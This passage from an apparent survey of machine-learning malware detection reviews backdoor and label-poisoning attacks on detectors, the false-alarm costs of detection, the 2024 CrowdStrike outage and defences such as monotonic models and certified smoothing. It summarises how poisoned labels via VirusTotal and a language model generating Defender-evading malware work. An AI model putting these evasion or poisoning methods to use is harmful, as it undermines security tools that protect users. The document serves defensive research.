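The researchers tested this on about 135,000 harmless Android apps and 15,000 malicious ones from 400 families. Four backdoor detection methods, including MNTD, did not reliably detect the attack. It became slightly easier to detect when they built the trigger into working apps, because the added code had side effects on other features.

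Later researchers have looked for better triggers and better files to poison. *RAMP* (2026) focuses on which harmless files the attacker should use and cites evidence that those resembling malware work better. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how the trigger's values affect how likely the attack is to succeed and to be discovered.

### Turning the labels against the detector

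*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can sometimes control the labels, contrary to the assumption behind all these backdoor attacks. Many antivirus engines still look for short, specific byte patterns, while a learned detector usually scores a much larger part of the file. A small change can therefore reverse the engines' verdicts while leaving the file almost the same to the learned detector. If a company trains its detector on the altered file with the resulting false label, the detector may also misjudge the original.

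The team used 13 antivirus engines to label the training data for eight detectors. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. On average, the poisoned detectors misjudged 92% of these targets, although the poisoned files for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. In a training set the size of EMBER's, that would be 360 files. The detectors' average F1 score on other files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Against the most effective of six defences, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

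The researchers also submitted altered files to VirusTotal. They could make harmless programs collect enough malicious verdicts to exceed the thresholds that dataset builders commonly use for labelling malware. Altered malware received far fewer malicious verdicts than before, but the researchers say only that it could potentially be labelled harmless. VirusTotal uses many more engines than the 13 in the main experiment, so an attacker has more verdicts to reverse.

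### Behavioural data and deployed products

The backdoor and false-label experiments on Windows programs used static features or the files themselves, so their success rates do not apply to behavioural detectors. A behavioural trigger would have to appear in the trace when the company ran the poisoned program, and again when the malware ran on a victim's computer. The tests of disguised malware showed that the same program can leave a different trace each time it runs.

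Like the work on Malheur, *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) concerns behavioural data, in this case network traffic. It notes that backdoors are considered hard to insert into network intrusion detectors. Its attacker must add a trigger and change the label, for example by publishing a poisoned dataset or bribing someone at a company that labels data.

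These experiments poisoned research models or an open-source tool, so they are not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial detector. The VirusTotal test comes closest to a deployed system, because it changed verdicts on a service that supplies real training data. A security company could still reject the files, combine the verdicts with its own checks, or give more weight to files it has vetted.

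### What a false alarm costs

An attacker who gets a harmless program labelled as malware can damage its maker's reputation and sales. But most false alarms happen without an attacker. Even Windows Defender updates scored unusually high in tests by Kaya and colleagues.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does next. If it only shows a warning, the user loses some time. If it quarantines a company's payroll program on payday, staff may go unpaid. A false alarm can therefore do more harm than the malware the product was meant to stop. A faulty detection can also reach every customer at once, whereas malware usually has to infect computers one by one.

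If analysts spent five minutes on each alarm, the 1,425 unfiltered false alarms a day from the sequence model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* would take them about 119 hours, a day's work for 15 people. A team of three would have to leave most alarms unread and could miss real attacks as a result.

Analysts may also stop taking alarms seriously, as Axelsson expected. An analyst who checked 100 of Kairos's alarms in Xiao and colleagues' Windows test would probably find only one or two real attacks, and might dismiss the next real one after a quick look. Staff can then notice far fewer attacks than the detector finds.

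Companies can reduce false alarms with *exclusions*, which tell the product to ignore certain files, folders or programs. For example, a detector might flag the new programs that a software company's programmers create every day, because nobody has seen them before. An administrator might exclude the folder where these programs run. The alarms will stop, but malware saved in the same folder may also run unchecked. Excluding one exact file is safer, but the exclusion will stop working whenever the programmers change the program, so security staff will have to keep renewing it.

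### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon, a security product made by CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

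The cause was a faulty update to behavioural detection rules, not a wrong verdict by a learned model. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as "behavioral heuristics", separate from the product's AI. CrowdStrike includes its on-device models in full releases of the Falcon software but sends the rules from the cloud, so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the software.

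In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the Falcon software on each computer supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no problems for five months because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it.

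One of two new rules CrowdStrike sent on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st position. The company's checking program approved the rule because it also assumed the software would supply 21 values. When the software next evaluated the rule, it tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update. This number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

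### Why one error could stop Windows

When an ordinary program reads memory that it shouldn't, Windows can close that program and keep running. But Falcon runs partly in the Windows kernel, through a component called a driver, so an error there can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike says it works in the kernel because a driver there can see when any process starts or any program changes a file, and can block the action before it happens. The driver also loads early during startup, so it can watch for malware that launches before ordinary programs. Loading early made the faulty update worse, because many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

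Microsoft requires companies to sign their drivers and pass tests. But Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows architecture, told Geller of Cybersecurity Dive that these safeguards are "not bulletproof". CrowdStrike had each Falcon release tested with the rules available at the time, and the rule that caused the crash came later. Because that rule was configuration data, not a new driver, it could reach the kernel without further certification.

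### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike found several points at which it could have prevented the outage or limited the damage:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The rule definition and the software disagreed on the number of values | The software supplies all 21, and CrowdStrike checks the number when it builds a release |
| The software tried to read a value that did not exist | It checks the length of the list first |
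| Tests accepted anything in the 21st field | Tests require a particular value in each field |
| New rules lacked a staged rollout | Rules go to gradually larger groups of computers |
| Customers had little control over rule updates | Customers can choose when and where to install them |

The first three changes address this kind of error. A staged rollout also limits the damage from errors that nobody foresaw. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty rule to 1% of the 8.5 million computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. A staged rollout can also reveal a sudden rise in false alarms, but computers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack.

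CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code. It kept its kernel driver, arguing that Windows did not yet let a strong security product work entirely without one.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that companies in its antivirus partner programme must now release updates gradually, watch for problems and test their incident response plans. It also announced quick machine recovery, a Windows feature that lets Microsoft send a repair to computers that can't start. In 2024, staff had to repair many machines by hand.

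A larger change is the Windows Endpoint Security Platform, which lets security products run as ordinary programs while Windows handles the work in the kernel. Microsoft made it generally available on 17 November 2026, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. With this design, an error like the one in 2024 would probably stop the security product but not Windows, which would run without that product's protection until the product restarted.

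ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that the first version covers files, processes, the registry and Windows' internal system objects. Windows informs the security product about an action, and the product can ask Windows to block it in supported cases. Network connections are not among the four categories, so a detector that uses them will need another source for that part of its trace.

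Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support the platform in some products by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to do so in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft planned only a preview for its own Defender that quarter. CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to Falcon's kernel protection, not a replacement, and Microsoft has not banned security drivers from the kernel. Falcon customers will therefore still partly depend on a driver that could crash Windows.

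Products that leave the kernel can still slow a computer down or block harmless programs. They will also rely more on Microsoft for the events they analyse, so if Windows fails to report an action, several competing detectors could miss the same attack.

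## Making behaviour-based detectors harder to evade

Malware authors can evade a behavioural detector by adding harmless actions, replacing suspicious ones, or writing malware newer than its training data. Defences exist against all three, but most raise more false alarms or miss more ordinary malware. Researchers have tested several of these defences only on static files, so it is often unclear how well they would work on recorded behaviour.

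### Training on altered attacks

In *adversarial training*, developers alter malicious examples as an attacker might, then train the detector to recognise the altered versions too. In its full form, the method looks for the model settings *θ* that minimise

the average over malicious examples *x* of max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*),

where *δ* is a change the attacker could make and *L* is the training loss. The model therefore trains on whichever change would fool it most. Nobody can try every possible change to a program, so developers use a limited set, and an attacker may find a change outside it.

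In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024), Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues used adversarial training to make QuasarNix, their detector of malicious Linux commands, harder to evade. QuasarNix looks for *reverse shells*, in which a compromised computer connects to an intruder's machine and takes commands from it. The intruder can set this up with ordinary Linux tools, so there may be no malicious file to scan.

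The researchers had few real examples, so they generated malicious commands from templates, using 70% of the templates for training and the rest for testing. The harmless commands came from a company network of about 50,000 Linux machines. Before any attempt at evasion, the generated variety made a large difference:

| Detector | Detected at 1 false alarm in 100,000 | Detected at 1 in 1,000,000 |
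|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, trained on one version of each attack | 7.12% | Not reported |
| Decision trees, trained on many versions | 99.94% | 96.93% |
| Convolutional network, trained on many versions | 99.59% | 99.30% |

The figures in the last column are less certain than they look because the test included only about 235,000 harmless commands. A single false alarm would be a rate of about 4 in a million, and a detector that raised none could still have a true rate of up to about 13 in a million. The network produces about 12 million events a day, so a detector that checked them all might raise 12 false alarms a day or as many as about 150.

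The team then altered the malicious commands without letting the simulated attacker see the detector's scores or verdicts. They tested four models:

| Change to the malicious commands | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Added harmless text | Decision trees still detected at least 93%, but the other models did much worse | The attack failed against all four models |
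| Rewrote the command to do the same thing differently | Decision trees and the convolutional network detected none at full strength | The attack became impractical |
| Did both | The best model detected 39% at full strength | The attack failed against all four models |

Training against both changes together did not reduce detection of unaltered commands. However, these tests did not measure detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million, so they do not show that the hardened models can resist evasion while keeping to that rate.

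Trizna and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting commands in an unfamiliar way might still evade detection, though they expect the rules of the Linux command language to limit the options. Adversarial training also made the decision trees rely more on signs of harmless activity. The most influential sign became a word common in the company's administrative commands, and an attacker who knew this might try adding the word to malicious commands.

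Retraining may still add errors in detectors for other kinds of malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier work in which retraining on altered PDF files drastically increased false positives.

### Models whose score cannot fall

A *monotonic model*, such as Kaspersky's behavioural network, gives no credit for harmless features. If every feature of program *x′* is at least as large as the same feature of program *x*, the model must satisfy

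*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*).

Adding actions to a program never lowers its score in a monotonic model. Suppose a detector flags any program that scores at least 4. An ordinary model gives 3 points for overwriting documents and 2 for starting at login, and subtracts 3 for showing a progress window. A program that does the first two scores 5 and is flagged, but if it also shows a progress window, its score drops to 2 and it evades detection. The monotonic model can't subtract points, so it ignores the window.

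| Program | Overwrites documents | Starts at login | Shows progress window | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| Ransomware with an added window | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, missed | 5, flagged |
| Backup program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, allowed | 5, false alarm |

The disguised ransomware and the backup program have the same values for all three features, so no model could distinguish them using these features alone. The developer needs a feature that malware can't easily imitate, such as a digital signature from a trusted software company.

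In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined features of 1.1 million programs scanned by VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. Some features came from the files, and others from running the programs in a sandbox. The researchers kept only those that an attacker could not easily change in the direction that would lower the detector's score. For example, they kept file operations, because ransomware has to read and write files, but dropped internet addresses and mutex names. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

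The monotonic model caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, averaged over five test periods. An ordinary model with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The researchers describe the difference of about 13 percentage points as the trade-off for security. Even an attacker who knows every detail of the monotonic model can't evade it by making the changes the researchers considered easy.

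Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, provide evidence from behaviour alone. The team, mostly from Kaspersky, used 2.9 million sandbox logs for training and 1.2 million for testing. They measured how often a randomly chosen malicious program scored above a randomly chosen harmless one:

| Model | Scored once, on the complete log | Highest score at any point in the log |
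|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.9998% | 51.1% |
| Best monotonic network | 99.4% | 99.4% |

On complete logs, the monotonic model ranked about 6,200 in every million pairs wrongly, compared with two for the ordinary model. The loss looks small, but it could matter for a product that needs very few false alarms.

The second column is closer to how a product works, because a product has to decide while the program is still running. The ordinary model's score rose and fell as actions appeared, and many harmless programs looked malicious at some point, so the model did little better than guessing. The researchers trained this model only on complete logs, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison, and they calculated its 51.1% from a sample of 1,000 logs. All the logs came from the company's own sandbox, so both models would probably do worse on users' computers.

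In one example, the monotonic model flagged ransomware after about 350 events. Stopping the program then would have saved the remaining files.

Inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues, Microsoft added its first monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018. These models scored descriptions of files, not recorded behaviour. In 2019 Microsoft had three, and said that one of them "uniquely" blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month, which presumably means that its other models missed those cases. It did not publish the monotonic models' false-positive rate.

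Attackers can still lower a monotonic score by removing or hiding suspicious actions, as malware does when it stops early in a sandbox. They may also find another way to do the same harm, or divide the work among several programs so that none scores high enough to be flagged.

A provenance graph can connect those programs. *SoK* describes R-CAID, a graph detector that ties its embeddings to the root cause of an activity. In principle, this should make it harder to hide an attack by putting harmless steps between the break-in and the damage.

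### Guarantees that hold within a limit

A *certified* defence mathematically guarantees that no change to the input below a stated limit will alter the verdict. One common method, *randomised smoothing*, makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large, a small change to the original input can't reverse the result.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, applied this to static features of Windows files. Their detector makes 50 copies of a file's 2,381 features, deletes some groups of features in each copy, and adds random noise to some of the rest. It then calculates a limit

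*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *σ* is the amount of noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of how often the majority verdict would occur, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a distance using the normal distribution. In their example, 90 of 100 copies look malicious. That gives a *p* of about 0.78 and, with *σ* at 0.3, a limit of about 0.23.

This limit would be very small for a feature that counts something, because adding one item would change the count by 1, more than four times the guaranteed distance. The formula also comes from a method that adds noise to every input number, so the guarantee probably doesn't apply unchanged to a detector that deletes some features and adds noise to only a few others.

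The attack in their main test was also weak. It used software that rewrote the malware's code without changing its function, and the undefended model still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, compared with 99.86% for the defended model. The defence made a large difference only when the researchers also added artificial noise to the features. With 40% of the feature groups affected, the undefended model caught 84.14% and the defended model 99.60%. But this noise resembled the noise used in the defended model's training, and there may be no working program with the resulting features.

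*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) divides a file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes the majority vote, which limits the effect of changing or inserting a block of content. Suppose 80 of 100 chunks are classified as malicious. An attacker who alters 20 chunks still leaves at least 60 malicious votes, so the verdict stays the same, but one who alters 40 could reverse it.

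A similar guarantee for a behavioural trace would hold only up to a set number of added actions. In one collection, Digregorio and colleagues needed only 27 added calls on average to fool a detector, so a guarantee covering five would be of little use. A malware author can usually add many more, because nobody inspects a program's trace for small differences as they might a photograph.

### Learning which changes an attacker can make

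Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that a guarantee should depend on the kinds of change an attacker can make, not their size. If *P′* is any program that the attacker can make from *P*, they want

*f*(*φ*(*P*)) ≥ *τ* to imply *f*(*φ*(*P′*)) ≥ *τ*,

where *φ* turns a program into features. A monotonic model satisfies this if the attacker can only increase its features. Many common features don't meet that condition. For example, adding harmless content to a file lowers the proportion of suspicious content even though the suspicious content is still there. On standard file features, a monotonic network resisted attacks on only 71.5% of malware samples, fewer than the 82% that an ordinary network resisted.

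Researchers at the French research institute Inria and the German security centre CISPA built ERDALT, a framework for finding features that are harder for attackers to manipulate. If an attacker replaces one call to a Windows function with a call to an equivalent function, the count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns combinations like this from examples of altered malware, then passes them to a monotonic network.

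The researchers tried eight automatic attacks on 200 malware samples that each model had recognised. They also tested a simpler method that discards every feature whose value fell in any known attack. In the table, a random forest is a group of decision trees that vote, and the ranking score is again the chance that a malicious program scores above a harmless one.

| Model and defence | Ranking score | Samples that no attack disguised |
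|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 91.6% | 82% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest, no defence | 96.2% | 81% |
| Random forest, discarding unsafe features | 95.2% | 100% |

The simpler method did better than ERDALT on both measures. ERDALT keeps more of the features, but in this test the extra information did not make up for its more restricted network.

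ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the developers know every possible change during training and each change always affects the features in the same way. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified. It scored 100% against eight attacks, but a different attack could still succeed.

The guarantees from ERDALT and both smoothing methods apply only to static features or file contents. Gimenez and colleagues leave a version for recorded behaviour to future work. They mention one certification scheme for behavioural detectors but say it covers only small changes. The monotonic models that Chistyakov and colleagues tested give a guarantee for behaviour, but only against added actions.

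### Rejecting unfamiliar programs and retraining

A detector can also decline to classify a program that looks too different from its training data. Transcend, a method for detecting concept drift in malware classifiers, and its successor take this approach. In a simple version, the detector scores how unfamiliar each program is and compares that score with the scores of 1,000 known programs. If only five of the known programs (0.5%) score at least as high, a detector with a 1% cut-off would decline to classify the new one.

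If the product lets rejected programs run, malware can get through by looking unusual, but if it blocks them, users can't run new software. Kaya and colleagues' filter rejected 39% of harmless endpoint traces, so a company with 1,000,000 harmless runs a day could have 390,000 without a verdict. Rejection is therefore more useful for showing a vendor that its model is out of date than for protecting a computer directly.

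The usual remedy is to retrain. Incer and colleagues show how quickly an ordinary model can age:

| Model | Test period | Malware caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data up to March 2013 | Immediately afterwards | 68% | 0.9% |
| Same model | From February 2014 | 58% | 9.6% |
| Same model | From June 2014 | 47% | 3.8% |
| Trained on data up to June 2014 | Immediately afterwards | 77% | 0.9% |

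False alarms became ten times as common in less than a year. The monotonic model degraded in much the same way, falling from 57% to 44% by June 2014, so its resistance to added features gave little protection against drift.

A summary figure can hide this kind of change. *Dynamic Analysis of Executables to Detect and Characterize Malware* (2017) tested system-call detectors on data newer than their training data. The detectors' accuracy on malware and accuracy on harmless programs averaged 90% to 95%. The paper warns that this average may stay about the same in operation even if the share of malware caught and the share of alarms that are correct change significantly. For example, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of malware and 90% of harmless programs has the same average as one with the two figures reversed, but raises twice as many false alarms.

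Retraining also requires labels for the new programs. Many antivirus engines miss new malware at first, so a model retrained too early on their verdicts may learn to treat that malware as harmless. An analyst can label programs more accurately but takes longer. At 20 minutes per program, labelling 100 programs a day would take more than 33 hours each day.

Choosing which programs to send to analysts can reduce the cost of manual review. Incer and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection rose from 72% to 89% when a person checked a small number of programs that the model selected. But an attacker who submits poisoned files gets another chance each time the vendor retrains the model.

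### Combining several detectors

A change that fools one detector may not fool another that uses different information. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) tested three static detectors. One used a file's raw bytes, another used features extracted from the file, and the third compared chunks of the file with those of known files. Malware altered to evade one detector generally did not evade the others, especially when their designs differed greatly. The paper recommends combining detectors by majority vote. An attacker can still try to fool two of the three, but this requires larger changes, which leave patterns that are easier to recognise.

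The voting rule determines how the errors combine. If three detectors each catch 80% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Rule for flagging a program | Malware caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags it | 99.2% | 2.97% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Detectors tend to miss the same difficult programs. Incer and colleagues combined a monotonic model that caught 56% of malware with an ordinary one that caught 69%, and flagged a program if either model did. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the combination would have caught about 86% of malware, but it caught 73%, at a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

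That is still close to the ordinary model's usual performance, and it keeps much of the protection. An attacker limited to the easy changes can't hide the 56% that the monotonic model catches, but may be able to hide the other 17%. Microsoft also runs monotonic models alongside ordinary ones, but combines their results with another trained model. If a low ordinary score can outweigh a high monotonic one in that model, attackers could again evade detection by adding harmless features. Microsoft doesn't say in its description whether it prevents this.

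Combining file and behaviour models, as Defender does, means an attacker has to evade two different kinds of detection. *Trident* (2026) notes that malware authors have several ways to defeat static analysis, but find it much harder to change a program's behaviour and still achieve their aim.

Running models on a server also hinders the private testing that made the Cylance bypass possible, because the attacker has to send the server information that the vendor can examine. The server can also connect events that look harmless on their own, such as an email attachment opened on one computer and an unusual sign-in on another.

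These measures don't stop every new program. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, Outflank's language model took three months to train, and its programs evaded Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 12 programs on average for one success. The programs that failed first could alert the vendor if the attacker tested them on a computer connected to the vendor's cloud service.

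### Protecting the recorded events

All these defences assume that the detector receives a true record of what happened. *SoK* points out that even a mathematical guarantee may no longer hold if an attacker deletes or falsifies records. For example, a monotonic score can fall when the attacker deletes actions from the log.

Immediately sending events to a server protects those recorded before an attacker takes control of the sensor, but a compromised sensor can still omit or falsify later events. The server can treat it as a warning if reports suddenly stop, though a laptop may also stop reporting because its owner has closed the lid. Other records can sometimes reveal a missing event, as when a network device logs a connection that the computer did not report.

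Records can be incomplete without any tampering. Trizna and colleagues found that, for one reverse shell, a logging tool recorded the start of the command shell but left out the part that connected it to the network. The recorded text could also have come from an ordinary administrative task, so better training would not have recovered the missing evidence.

### How the defences compare

Monotonic models have the strongest combination of behavioural evidence and use in products, although they address only added features.

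| Defence | Attack or problem addressed | Evidence on behavioural data | Use in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Changes similar to those in training | Linux command logs with generated attacks | QuasarNix models are public, but no named product uses them |
| Monotonic models | Added harmless features or actions | Kaspersky's sandbox logs, and mixed file and sandbox features | Kaspersky for behaviour, Microsoft for files |
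| Randomised and chunk-based smoothing | Changes below a calculated limit | None from the tests described, which used static files | None reported |
| ERDALT and discarding unsafe features | Known ways to alter a file | None, because the tests used static files | None reported |
| Rejecting unfamiliar programs | Concept drift and other unfamiliar data | A filter rejected 39% of harmless endpoint traces | None reported |
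| Retraining | New malware and new harmless software | Mixed file and sandbox features | Routine |
| Several detectors | Changes that fool only one model | A combined model that used some sandbox features | Microsoft and Kaspersky |
| Protecting the sensor and its records | Deleted or falsified events | No measured success rate | Security drivers such as CrowdStrike's, and cloud reporting |
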